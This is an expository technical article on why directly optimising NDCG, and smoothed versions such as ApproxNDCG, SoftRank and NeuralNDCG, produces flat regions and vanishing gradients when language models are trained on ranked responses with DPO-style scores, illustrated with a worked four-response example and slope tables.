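# Flat regions and vanishing gradients when ranking metrics such as NDCG are optimised directly

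## Ranked responses, NDCG and training by gradients

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures how well a list is ordered. It gives most weight to the top positions and equals 1 when the order is perfect. Web search engineers use it to grade how a search engine orders documents that human judges have rated. Since 2024, several research groups have also applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, by training a model to put a handful of candidate responses to one prompt in the right order. NDCG is awkward to train on directly because it depends only on the order of the model's scores, not on their exact values. It stays constant until two responses change places, so between swaps there is no slope for the standard training method to follow.

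### Responses and their labels

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response, given the prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are very small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compute the log probability of a response this way in *Beyond Pairs*. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log probability of about −139 in natural logarithms. The model can assign a probability to any text, including a person's answer or another model's, so a training list can mix responses from several sources.

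Lists of this kind go back at least to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To collect data faster, the team showed hired labellers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked them to rank the responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer.

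A reward model can grade new responses without human involvement, and later work relies on this. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, gathered nine responses per prompt, graded them with a public reward model and kept eight: the two best, the two worst and four at random from the rest. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, also used eight, but their reward model compared responses two at a time. A response's grade was its average chance of winning against the responses in its list, so the grade depended on what else was in the list. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, instead fixed the order by rule. Each prompt, in a language such as Korean or Swahili, comes with a good and a bad response in that language and a good and a bad one in English. The good response in the prompt's own language ranks first and the bad English one last.

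The fixed quality grade of a response is its *label*, wherever the grade comes from. Labels are noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A *correctly ordered list* is one whose order agrees with its labels, which may not be the order most readers would choose.

### The score and the gradient step

A label stays fixed during training. The *score*, the number by which the model itself sorts the responses, moves. Most of the work on ranked responses takes its score from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a response y to a prompt x,

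score(y) = β · log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

where p is the probability under the model in training, p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a positive constant. The reference model is normally the same model as it stood before this stage of training. All scores therefore start at zero and come apart only as training proceeds.

The formula is derived from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from the reference model. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. The exact solution gives each response y to a prompt x the probability p_ref(y | x) · exp(reward / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β · log(p / p_ref) + β · log Z(x). The last term is the same for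 every response to a prompt, so it cancels when responses are compared, leaving the score. Rafailov and colleagues therefore interpret the score as a reward implicit in the model.

Scores of ordinary size correspond to large changes in probability. With β at 0.1, a score of 1.2 means that the trained model assigns the response about 163,000 times the probability that the reference model does. Over 200 tokens, though, this amounts to raising each token's probability by about 6%. The score also doesn't measure how probable a response is in absolute terms. For that reason, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, replace it with the average log probability per token plus a term that depends on the response's rank. The DPO score remains the common choice.

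Training changes scores by changing the model's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its probabilities. The *gradient* of an objective is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter changes slightly. A *gradient step* adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the objective, moving those with steeper slopes further and leaving those with zero slope unchanged.

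An objective J that depends on scores can reach a parameter θ only through them, and the chain rule of calculus separates the two links:

∂J/∂θ = Σ (∂J/∂score) · (∂score/∂θ), summed over the responses in the list.

The factor ∂score/∂θ comes from the model and equals β times the gradient of the response's log probability, because the reference model is fixed. The factor ∂J/∂score comes from the objective alone and can be calculated by hand for a list of four numbers.

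### NDCG on a list of four

NDCG pairs a value for each response with a weight for each position. The *gain* of a response is 2^label − 1, so that each extra grade roughly doubles its value. The *discount* of a position is 1 / log₂(1 + rank), with rank 1 at the top; it falls from 1 through 0.631 and 0.5 to 0.431 at rank 4. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is the sum, over the list, of gain times discount. The *ideal DCG* is the DCG of the same responses in the order of their labels, and

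NDCG = DCG / ideal DCG.

NDCG@k does the same using only the top k positions. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) points out that the base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels in the division.

Take four responses A, B, C and D with labels 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their gains are 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the ideal DCG is 7 + 3 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5, or about 9.39. Suppose that the model in training gives them these scores:

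| Response | Label | Gain | Score | Rank by score | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.631 | 4.417 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.431 | 0.000 |

B ranks first although A has the better label. The DCG is 7.92 and the NDCG is about 0.843. The *gap* between two responses is the score of the one with the better label minus the score of the other. The gap between A and B is −0.8, and the other five gaps are positive.

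A mistake at the bottom lowers NDCG far less. If C and D were swapped instead of A and B, NDCG would be 0.993. Even the complete reversal, with D first and A last, scores 0.548, so a poor order can have a value that looks respectable on a scale from 0 to 1. This problem is worse for long lists. Wang and colleagues prove that with the logarithmic discount, NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking function as the list grows without limit, although it can still distinguish the better of two substantially different functions.

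Truncating the list makes NDCG penalise errors at the top more heavily. In the example, NDCG@2 is 0.834 and NDCG@1 is 3/7, or 0.429. Zhao and colleagues write that NDCG@2 reaches its maximum as soon as the best response outscores the second best, but this is true only if both also outscore every other response.

The scale of the labels also matters. Reward models often give grades between 0 and 1, and on that range 2^label − 1 is always within 0.09 of the label, so the gain no longer doubles with each grade. With labels of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same scores would give an NDCG of 0.899, and putting B ahead of A would lower NDCG by 0.10 instead of 0.16.

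### The case for NDCG as a training objective

DPO in its usual form learns from pairs of responses, applying to each pair the loss log(1 + e^(−gap)), which shrinks as the better response's lead in score grows. A list of four can be split into six pairs, but each pair then counts the same wherever it stands in the list. In the *LiPO* paper, Liu and colleagues object to this, and also to methods that use the whole ranking but ignore the label values. Such methods treat a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG by 0.17 in the first list but by only 0.004 in the second, where their labels are nearly equal. Swapping two responses with equal labels leaves NDCG unchanged.

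In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, a revised version of their 2024 paper, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) argue that a DPO loss below log 2 (about 0.693) guarantees the right order for a single pair, but not for more than two responses. In the example list, the average loss over the six pairs is 0.383, yet B still ranks first. An NDCG of 1 does guarantee the right order, at least when no two labels are equal.

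NDCG gives more weight to the top of the list. This suits search, where people look at the first results far more than at later ones. The analogy is looser for a chatbot, which shows its user one response and never sorts anything, so the list exists only in training. The idea that still applies is that telling an excellent response from a good one matters more than telling a bad one from a worse one. NDCG can be perfect even if the probability of all four responses falls, provided that their scores end up in the right order.

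Zhou and colleagues make a more practical case for optimising NDCG. Researchers usually judge a language model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its response to a rival's, but no common training loss optimises win rates directly. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that win rates correlate with the share of pairs a model orders correctly, and that models trained with existing methods order fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on standard datasets. A measure of order might therefore be a better training target. However, they acknowledge that the link between win rates and NDCG itself was unexplored, so their argument is a reason to try training on NDCG, not evidence that it works.

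The difficulty of training directly on a ranking metric predates chatbots. In *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), Burges, Ragno and Le warned that training on one measure and reporting another was likely to hurt accuracy, but noted that the derivatives of measures like NDCG are everywhere zero or undefined. The usual remedy is a *smoothed metric*, a differentiable function that approximates NDCG by replacing hard ranks with soft ones. Because NDCG changes in steps, a smoothed metric that follows it closely has nearly flat regions too, and the gradient there can be close to zero while the model still ranks a worse response above a better one. The evidence on how often this happens, how much it hinders training and whether other losses avoid it varies in strength. There are mathematical proofs about the shape of the objectives, but some findings about language models trained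 on ranked responses rest on single training runs.

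## Calculus on the exact metric: zero gradient almost everywhere

NDCG depends only on the order of the scores, so Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of a class of scoring functions that produce the same order, rather than of a single function. The gradient of NDCG is therefore zero wherever it exists.

### Why NDCG is constant between ties

K responses with distinct scores can be ranked in K! orders, which is 24 for four responses and 40,320 for eight. If the K scores are the coordinates of a point in K-dimensional space, each order corresponds to a region of that space. The example list lies in the region where B scores highest, followed by A, C and D.

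Let m be the smallest difference between any two scores. If every score changes by less than m/2, the gap between any two scores changes by less than m, so no response can overtake another. Every point in a region can therefore move a small distance in any direction without leaving the region. In the example, the scores are 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, so m is 0.8, and any changes smaller than 0.4 leave NDCG unchanged at about 0.843.

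A derivative is the limit of [J(s + h) − J(s)] / h as the change h shrinks to zero. Once h is smaller than m/2, the numerator is exactly zero, so the limit is zero too.

The exceptions are ties, where two responses have equal scores. The ties for each pair of responses form a surface, so a list of four has six surfaces and a list of eight has 28. These surfaces separate the regions. Each has one dimension fewer than the space around it and so has no volume, which is why mathematicians say that the gradient is zero "almost everywhere". *ScoreStop* (Hines and Hines, 2026), a paper on when to stop training, describes NDCG as piecewise constant, with jumps along the surfaces where the order changes.

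Crossing one of these surfaces swaps two neighbours in the list. If they stand at ranks r and r + 1, the size of the change in NDCG is

jump = (difference in gain) × (discount at r − discount at r + 1) / ideal DCG.

For A and B this is 4 × 0.369 / 9.39, or 0.157. The table shows what happens when A's score varies and the other three stay fixed.

| Score of A | Order | NDCG | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
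| Below −0.5 | B, C, D, A | 0.708 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0.3 | B, C, A, D | 0.759 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 2.0 | B, A, C, D | 0.843 | 0 |
| Above 2.0 | A, B, C, D | 1.000 | 0 |

Raising A from 1.2 to 1.99 leaves NDCG at 0.843. NDCG jumps to 1 when A passes 2.0 and stays there whether A rises to 3 or to 300.

At exactly 2.0, the value depends on how ties are handled. McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, point out that tied scores allow several orders and that one remedy is to average over them. The formula in *Hashing as Tie-Aware Learning to Rank* (2017) has the same effect because it gives each tied response the average discount of the tied positions. With A and B tied at the top, averaging gives an NDCG of 0.921, halfway up the step. The derivative still doesn't exist there, because a tiny rise h in A's score adds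 0.079 to NDCG, and 0.079 / h grows without limit as h shrinks.

Ties matter, although they occupy no volume, because training with the DPO score starts at a tie. All the scores are initially zero, where all 24 regions meet. Rolínek, Musil and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation*, observe that any metric based on ranks takes all its values in the neighbourhood of a complete tie. For the example labels, NDCG averages 0.750 over the 24 orders, and an arbitrarily small change in the scores can produce values from 0.548 to 1. Ordinary software still computes a zero gradient at the tie, because it breaks the tie by some fixed rule and then treats the ranks as constants. Training on NDCG alone would therefore not take even its first step.

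The flat regions also extend without limit, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves the order. The constant β in the DPO score is such a multiplier, so changing it cannot change NDCG or move a model out of a flat region.

### From scores to parameters

The chain rule extends the result to the model itself. For any parameter θ, if no two scores in the list are equal,

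∂NDCG/∂θ = Σ (∂NDCG/∂score) · (∂score/∂θ) = Σ 0 · (∂score/∂θ) = 0.

The gradient is zero however strongly the scores respond to θ, even in a model with billions of parameters. Adding NDCG as an extra term to another loss therefore leaves that loss's gradient unchanged. The extra term changes the reported loss but has no effect on training.

Sorting alone makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. *RLPO* (2026), a method for ranking reviews with a language model, computes changes in NDCG from the sorted list and uses them as fixed weights on a differentiable pairwise loss, so no gradient has to pass through the sort.

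The proof does not depend on NDCG's particular gains and discounts. Burges and colleagues stated in 2006 that any measure that depends only on the sorted order and the labels is, as a function of the scores, at every point either flat or discontinuous. This includes average precision, a common measure for lists with only relevant and irrelevant items, and the share of pairs in the right order, which Zhou and colleagues link to win rates. Burges and colleagues added that looking only at the top few positions does not remove the difficulty, because finding out which documents are at the top requires sorting all of them. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026), on recommendation with language models, still gives as the basic difficulty in optimising list metrics that they are discrete and non-differentiable.

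### Four kinds of flat region

How much a zero gradient matters depends on where the scores lie.

A correctly ordered list has the maximum NDCG of 1. A smooth objective would also have zero gradient at an interior maximum, so the zero gradient here is not a defect if NDCG is the only goal.

The gradient is also zero when a list is wrongly ordered and NDCG could still improve. With four items that all have different labels, 23 of the 24 orders are wrong, and correcting the complete reversal would raise NDCG by 0.452. The gradient is zero whether A's score is below B's by 0.01 or by 100, so it doesn't show how far the scores must move to improve the order. Any wrongly ordered list contains two neighbours with the worse one on top, and swapping them raises NDCG because the discount falls at every rank. A procedure that tried such swaps could get from the complete reversal to the correct order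 in six moves, but the gradient doesn't indicate which swap to try.

The metric also stays flat across a tie in score between responses with equal labels. If C and D both had label 0, the regions on either side of their tie would merge into one. With four good responses graded 1 and four bad ones graded 0, the 40,320 orders reduce to 70 distinguishable ones. This does no harm, since the labels give no reason to prefer either order within an equally labelled pair. Such pairs are rare when a reward model gives decimal grades, but they dominate in recommendation data like that used in *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). There, a label records only whether a user has interacted with an item, and the user has never interacted with most items.

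Truncation creates more flat regions, because swaps below the cutoff leave NDCG@k unchanged even if the labels differ. For example, the order A, C, D, B has an NDCG@2 of 0.858. To reach second place, B has to pass D and then C, but passing D does not change NDCG@2. The other two swaps of neighbours lower it. A procedure that accepted only improving swaps of neighbours would stall here, although it would not stall on the full metric.

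Full and truncated NDCG can also rank two lists in opposite order. The order A, D, B, C has a slightly higher NDCG than A, C, D, B (0.951 against 0.950) but a clearly lower NDCG@2 (0.787 against 0.858). Yang and colleagues give a similar example with NDCG@5 and use it to argue that training towards the full metric can make the truncated one worse.

### Averaging over prompts

The training objective is the average NDCG over the lists for many prompts. A finite average of step functions is still a step function, so its derivative is zero wherever none of the lists contains a tie. Averaging makes the steps smaller, and there are more of them. With 10,000 lists of four, swapping A and B in one list moves the average by about 0.000016, and there are up to 60,000 tie surfaces instead of six.

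NDCG changes in steps as a model's weights change, but its curve can look smooth when viewed at a coarse scale. Yue and Burges (2007) wanted to know whether they could estimate a gradient from such a curve, so in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for Learning to Rank* they plotted average NDCG while shifting one weight of a trained ranking model at a time. On artificial data, the curve grew smoother as they went from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 queries. On data from a commercial search engine, also with 10,000 queries, an enlarged section of the curve still showed jumps and many small local optima.

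The steps can also mislead someone who monitors only NDCG. A common rule is to end training when the metric on held-out data stops improving. Hines and Hines tested the strictest version of this rule, which stops at the first failure to improve, in a simulated ranking task with 20 held-out queries. It typically selected the model from round 3, although test results were best at around round 102. In their three simulated tasks without a ranking metric, the same rule typically selected a model from between rounds 29 and 47. Flat stretches probably explain part of the difference, but an average over 20 queries is also noisy.

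The gradient can be nonzero if the metric is an expectation over an unlimited population of prompts instead of a finite average. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, draw this distinction for the error rate of a binary classifier, which changes in steps on a finite training set but is differentiable at most parameter values over a population with a smooth probability density.

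For NDCG, the slope of the expectation can be derived from one pair of responses per list. Let g be the gap between them, J the jump in NDCG when g rises through zero, and v = ∂g/∂θ the speed at which the gap responds to a parameter θ. Let f be the probability density of g over the population of prompts. Now raise θ by a small amount ε:

1. Each gap grows by about v · ε.
2. The lists that change order are those whose gap was negative but closer to zero than v · ε.
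3. If v is the same for all of them, their share of the population is about f(0) · v · ε.
4. Each of these lists gains J, so the expected NDCG rises by about f(0) · J · v · ε.

Dividing by ε, and averaging in case J and v differ from list to list, gives

slope = f(0) · E[J · v | g = 0].

If v is negative, lists cross zero in the other direction and lose J, and the formula still holds. For whole lists, the contributions of all pairs add up. Fries (2018), in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)*, derives the same expression for the value of a financial option that pays out only if a price ends above a threshold.

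The entire slope therefore comes from near-ties. Suppose A and B are the only responses that change places, J is 0.157 and v is 1 in every list, and the gaps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the average gap is −0.8, the density at zero is 0.290 and the slope is 0.046. If the average gap is −3, the density at zero is 0.0044 and the slope is 0.0007, about 65 times smaller. The second population has more lists in which B is wrongly ahead of A, and so more to gain, but very few of them are close to changing order.

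Mussmann and Liang prove a corresponding result for classifiers, that the gradient of the population error rate comes only from inputs on the boundary between the two predicted classes. They also show that following this gradient can lead to a poor classifier. The training procedure they study repeatedly picks examples near the boundary, so in effect it descends a smoothed version of the error rate. On simulated data it settled at error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the examples it started with.

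Standard training software cannot recover this slope by using more prompts, because it differentiates NDCG for each list and then averages the gradients, which are all zero. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the failure on a single step function with random noise added to its input. The expected value has a non-zero slope everywhere, yet the gradient from every sample is zero. The variance of these gradients is therefore also zero, so it can't be used to detect the poor estimate, as it normally would be.

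Estimates that use the function's values instead of its derivatives avoid this error. One such method adds random noise to the parameters and weights each noise sample by the function value it produces, so directions with higher values count for more. Suh and colleagues prove that this method gives the right slope on average even when the function has jumps, although individual estimates often vary widely.

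Fries instead estimates the density at zero from cases close to zero, which also requires a lot of data. In the example with an average gap of −0.8, only about 0.6% of lists have a gap within 0.01 of zero, so roughly two thirds of random batches of 64 prompts contain no such list. A wider window includes more lists, but some have jumps and speeds that differ from those at the tie. Fries therefore estimates the density and the average of J · v separately, with a suitable window width for each.

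### Limits of the proof

The proof concerns only the derivative of the exact metric and does not rule out optimising NDCG by other means. Rolínek and colleagues, who work on image retrieval and object detection, replace the zero gradient with the gradient of a continuous function that interpolates between the steps. Their procedure ranks the items, shifts the scores in the direction that would reduce the loss, ranks the items again and uses the difference between the two sets of ranks. If the shift is too small for any item to overtake another, the difference is still zero. A large shift gives more informative gradients, but the function then approximates the metric less closely. The method matched the best existing results on standard image-retrieval datasets. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) also gets a usable gradient for average precision from two rankings,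 the one the model scores highest and another that takes the loss into account.

*Beyond Static Best-of-N* criticises two further options. According to the paper, smooth substitutes for the metric, such as those with soft ranks, differ from the metric that evaluators use, and reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to the scale of the reward. The paper proposes a rival method, so there is an incentive to make the alternatives look weak, but its objections concern accuracy and stability and don't imply that optimisation is impossible.

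The proof also doesn't establish whether flatness in a correctly ordered list does any harm. Rolínek and colleagues argue that it can, because even a tiny lead is enough to maximise the metric during training, and a small difference between training and test data may then reverse the order. During training, they therefore subtract α/2 from the scores of relevant items and add α/2 to the others, where α is the desired lead. The metric then reaches its maximum only when every relevant item leads by more than α. The flat region moves but doesn't disappear, since a lead of 2α scores no higher than one just above α. How large a lead is useful on new prompts depends on how much the scores vary between training and use, which calculus on the metric cannot determine.

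## Calculus on smoothed metrics: where the slope vanishes again

NDCG changes in steps because a rank is a count of the responses ahead. *A general approximation framework for direct optimization of information retrieval measures* (Qin, Liu and Li, 2009) replaced each step with a smooth curve. The result, ApproxNDCG, is one of two smoothed metrics that Zhao and colleagues used to train language models. ApproxNDCG has a gradient everywhere, but it is close to zero wherever the curves follow the steps closely.

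### From a count to a sum of S-curves

The derivation has four steps.

1. Write NDCG as a sum over responses instead of positions, so that each response keeps its gain and only its rank can change: NDCG = (1 / ideal DCG) · Σ gain(y) / log₂(1 + rank(y)).
2. Write the rank as a count: rank(y) = 1 + Σ [1 if score(z) > score(y), otherwise 0], summed over the other responses z.
3. Replace each bracket with the logistic function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. This gives soft rank(y) = 1 + Σ σ(α · (score(z) − score(y))).
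4. Put the soft rank in place of the rank in the first formula.

The constant α sets how steep the S-curves are, and so how sharp the metric is. In the example list, where B (label 2) wrongly ranks above A (label 3), α = 1 gives soft ranks of 1.54 for B, 2.13 for A, 2.87 for C and 3.46 for D. The smoothed NDCG is 0.744, against an exact value of 0.843. With α = 25, every soft rank is within 10⁻⁸ of the true rank.

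Qin and colleagues prove that in a list of K items, an item's soft rank differs from its true rank by less than (K − 1) / (e^(αδ) + 1), where δ is the gap between its score and the nearest other score. The error in NDCG is at most 0.72 times the largest error in rank. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal. When all four responses tie, each has a soft rank of 2.5 for any α. The smoothed NDCG is then 0.648, whereas the exact NDCG averages 0.750 over the 24 possible orders.

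### The slope of a single comparison

The slope of σ(α · gap) with respect to the gap is ασ(1 − σ). It peaks at α/4 when the two scores are equal and falls off roughly as α · e^(−α · |gap|).

| Gap | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.249 | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.235 | 0.351 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| +1 or −1 | 0.197 | 0.033 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The slope depends on the size of the gap, not its sign. At α = 25, the gradient is therefore nearly zero for a pair with a gap of 1, whether its order is right or wrong. Saturation is reasonable if the order is right, since the pair needs no more correction, but a pair in the wrong order still needs correcting.

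The S-curve can't be both steep and very close to the step it replaces at the same point. If e is the distance between the two, the slope is αe(1 − e), so for a given α the slope shrinks along with the error. Qin and colleagues illustrate their method's accuracy with five documents and α = 100. The two documents with the closest scores differ by 0.067 and have soft ranks of 2.001 and 2.999. The slope for that pair is 0.12. For the next closest pair, 0.21 apart, it is 9 × 10⁻⁸, so only one of the ten pairs contributes a meaningful gradient. They add that raising α to 200 would keep their bound tight even for a list of 1,000 documents. That change would also cut the slope for the closest pair by a factor of more than 400.

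The S-curve climbs from 0 to 1 whatever the value of α, so the area under its slope is always 1. A larger α concentrates that area in a narrower spike around the tie, and the slope drops below 1% of its peak once the gap is wider than about 6/α. For a pair with a given gap, the slope is largest when α is about 1.54 divided by the gap. The best α is therefore about 15 for a gap of 0.1 and 1.5 for a gap of 1, so no single value suits every pair in a list.

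### The slope of the discount

The gradient also passes through the discount, which flattens further down the list. The magnitude of its slope at rank r is 1 / [ln 2 · (1 + r) · (log₂(1 + r))²]. (Qin and colleagues put ln 2 in the numerator in their appendix, which would multiply every gradient by 0.48 but leave its direction unchanged.) This magnitude is 0.721 at rank 1, 0.191 at rank 2, 0.054 at rank 4 and 0.016 at rank 8.

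Suppose a list has one good response and seven with a gain of zero. If the good response is last, the discount passes on only about 1/45 of the gradient that it would pass on at the top. This reduction does not depend on α, and it affects the response that most needs to move.

If the other responses also have gains, the push can even point the wrong way. Raising one response lowers another, and each pair contributes the following to the gradient on the better response's score:

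comparison slope × [gain of better × discount slope at its soft rank − gain of worse × discount slope at its soft rank] / ideal DCG.

The worse response receives an equal and opposite push. When the two are tied, their soft ranks are equal and the bracket is positive, which correctly pushes the better response up. When the worse one is well ahead, the discount is steeper at its rank, and the second term can outweigh the first. With A at rank 2 and B at rank 1, the terms are 7 × 0.191 = 1.34 and 3 × 0.721 = 2.16, so this pair pushes A down and B up.

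If C and D are far below, the reversal begins when A's score is more than about 1.56/α below B's, which is 0.063 at α = 25. As A's score rises from far below B's, the smoothed NDCG first falls from 0.843 to 0.836, then rises towards 1. The exact metric has no such dip. The smoothed metric dips because ApproxNDCG applies the discount to an average rank, and the discount factors for two responses at soft rank 1.5 add up to less than those for one response at rank 1 and one at rank 2.

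For widely separated responses in the top two positions, the push has the right sign only if the better response's gain is more than 3.8 times the worse one's. At ranks 7 and 8, the required ratio is 1.26. Labels of 3 and 2 give a ratio of 2.3, and labels between 0 and 1 often give less. The problem doesn't arise if the worse response has a gain of zero, as when items are labelled only as relevant or irrelevant.

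Truncation adds another place where the slope can vanish. Qin and colleagues approximate a top-k metric by multiplying each response's contribution by a second S-curve, which falls from 1 to 0 as the soft rank passes k + 0.5. With a steepness of 10 and k = 4, that curve's slope at rank 8 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Choosing the sharpness

The example list has an exact NDCG of 0.843, and correcting its order requires A's score to rise relative to B's.

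| α | Smoothed NDCG | Slope for A's score | Slope for B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.843 | −4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

At α = 1 or 2, a gradient step on the scores raises A faster than B, which reduces the error. At α = 5, the smoothed metric is within 0.004 of the exact one, but the step raises B faster than A. At α = 25, the step is almost zero.

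At low sharpness, the gradient is usable, but it is the gradient of a different objective from NDCG. At α = 1, about 88% of the gradient on A's score comes from comparisons with C and D, which A already outscores. The smoothed metric can also increase when the scores spread apart without changing order. Multiplying all four scores by 25 raises the smoothed NDCG from 0.744 to 0.843, even though B stays ahead of A.

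That multiplication has the same effect as raising α from 1 to 25. *SmoothI* (Thonet, Cinar and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about its own smoothed metric, whose error shrinks when α rises or, equivalently, when the scores are rescaled without changing their order. So even with α fixed, the metric becomes sharper if training spreads the scores, and any pairs still in the wrong order can end up in a flat region.

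Suppose again that the gaps between A and B across many prompts follow a normal distribution with mean −0.8 and standard deviation 1. The average comparison slope is then about 0.29 at both α = 25 and α = 100, because the few pairs near a tie have larger slopes at the higher α. Fewer lists contribute, however: in a batch of 128, about 18 have a gap close enough to zero to give more than 1% of the peak slope at α = 25, and only four or five do at α = 100. The standard deviation of the slope across lists roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.2.

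The literature often describes the drawback of sharpness as high variance. Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, write that a sharper approximation to sorting is more accurate but that its gradient estimates typically vary more. Vanishing gradients and high variance both come from the same narrow spike in the gradient, which is close to zero for most lists and large for a few.

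A closer approximation also has more of the metric's local optima, a difficulty that Qin and colleagues emphasise. They recommend restarting training from several random points or starting from a model trained with a more robust loss. Another option is to begin with low sharpness and raise it in stages.

### Noise and temperature in place of steepness

Other smoothed metrics have a constant with the same effect but a different name. *SoftRank* (Taylor, Guiver and colleagues, 2008) treats each score as normally distributed with standard deviation w and computes the probability that the response lands at each rank. The probability that the better response outscores the worse one is then an S-curve in gap / (w√2). Its slope at a gap of 1 or −1 is 0.22 when w is 1 and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ when w is 0.1.

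SoftRank averages the discount over the possible ranks instead of discounting the average rank. For two responses, its smoothed NDCG therefore rises steadily with the better one's chance of winning. For longer lists, it computes the rank probabilities by adding one rival at a time and treating the comparisons as independent. With four tied responses, this gives each response probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 for the four ranks, when all four should be 1/4. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the list length, which is a burden for a thousand documents but not for eight responses.

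NeuralSort, a method by Grover and colleagues, smooths the sorting operation itself. It produces a table of weights with one row per position, and each row shows how much every item counts towards that position. A temperature τ controls how much the items are blended. As τ approaches zero, each row puts all its weight on one item and the sort becomes exact. For two responses, the weight of the first in the top position is σ((score 1 − score 2) / τ), which is the ApproxNDCG curve with α = 1/τ.

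Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021), in *NeuralNDCG*, put these weights into NDCG. They illustrate the effect of the temperature τ with six items that have labels 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and scores between 0.01 and 0.65. At τ = 0.01 the softly sorted labels are almost exact. At τ = 1 they become 3.39, 2.98, 2.50, 2.02, 1.61 and 1.28, which add up to 13.78 instead of 14 because some items' weights do not sum to 1 across the positions. They correct this by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the weight matrix until each sums to 1.

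The effect of the temperature depends only on the ratio of the score gaps to τ, so the same temperature can be low for another list. Zhao and colleagues sort the scores 9, 5, 2 and 1 at τ = 1 and get 8.93, 4.94, 1.86 and 1.26, which is nearly exact because these scores are much further apart.

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski list a possible vanishing gradient among the weaknesses of ApproxNDCG and attribute it to the method's S-curve. NeuralSort has the same weakness, since its curve for two responses is identical to ApproxNDCG's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem in NeuralNDCG too, writing that plateaus with zero gradient appear as the approximation becomes more accurate, though the gradient there is tiny rather than exactly zero.

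### Log-probability ratios and the product αβ

The DPO score of a response is β times its log-ratio, log(p / p_ref). Each S-curve in ApproxNDCG therefore depends on α · β · (difference in log-ratio), and Zhao and colleagues note that the product αβ sets the accuracy of the approximation. (Their appendix contains a slip in the algebra. If R is the ratio of the two probability ratios, the curve is 1 / (1 + R^(αβ)), not 1 / (1 + e^(αβ) · R).)

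The constants α and β affect this loss only through the sharpness, so halving α and doubling β changes neither the loss nor its gradient. An experiment that varies β with α fixed therefore measures the effect of sharpness.

Zhao and colleagues used α = 25 and β = 0.1 for their main ApproxNDCG runs on a small model, so αβ = 2.5. The slopes below are per unit of log-ratio.

| Log-ratio gap, positive or negative | Score gap | α × score gap | Slope | Share of the slope at a tie |
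|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.017 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 25 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Less than 0.00000001% |

Small changes in the model can produce these gaps. If the model raises the probability of every token in one 200-token response by about 1% and lowers it by about 1% in another of the same length, the log-ratio gap between them is 4. Changes of about 2.5% give a gap of 10. In the example list, the gap of −0.8 between A and B corresponds to a log-ratio gap of −8, where the slope is 5 × 10⁻⁹.

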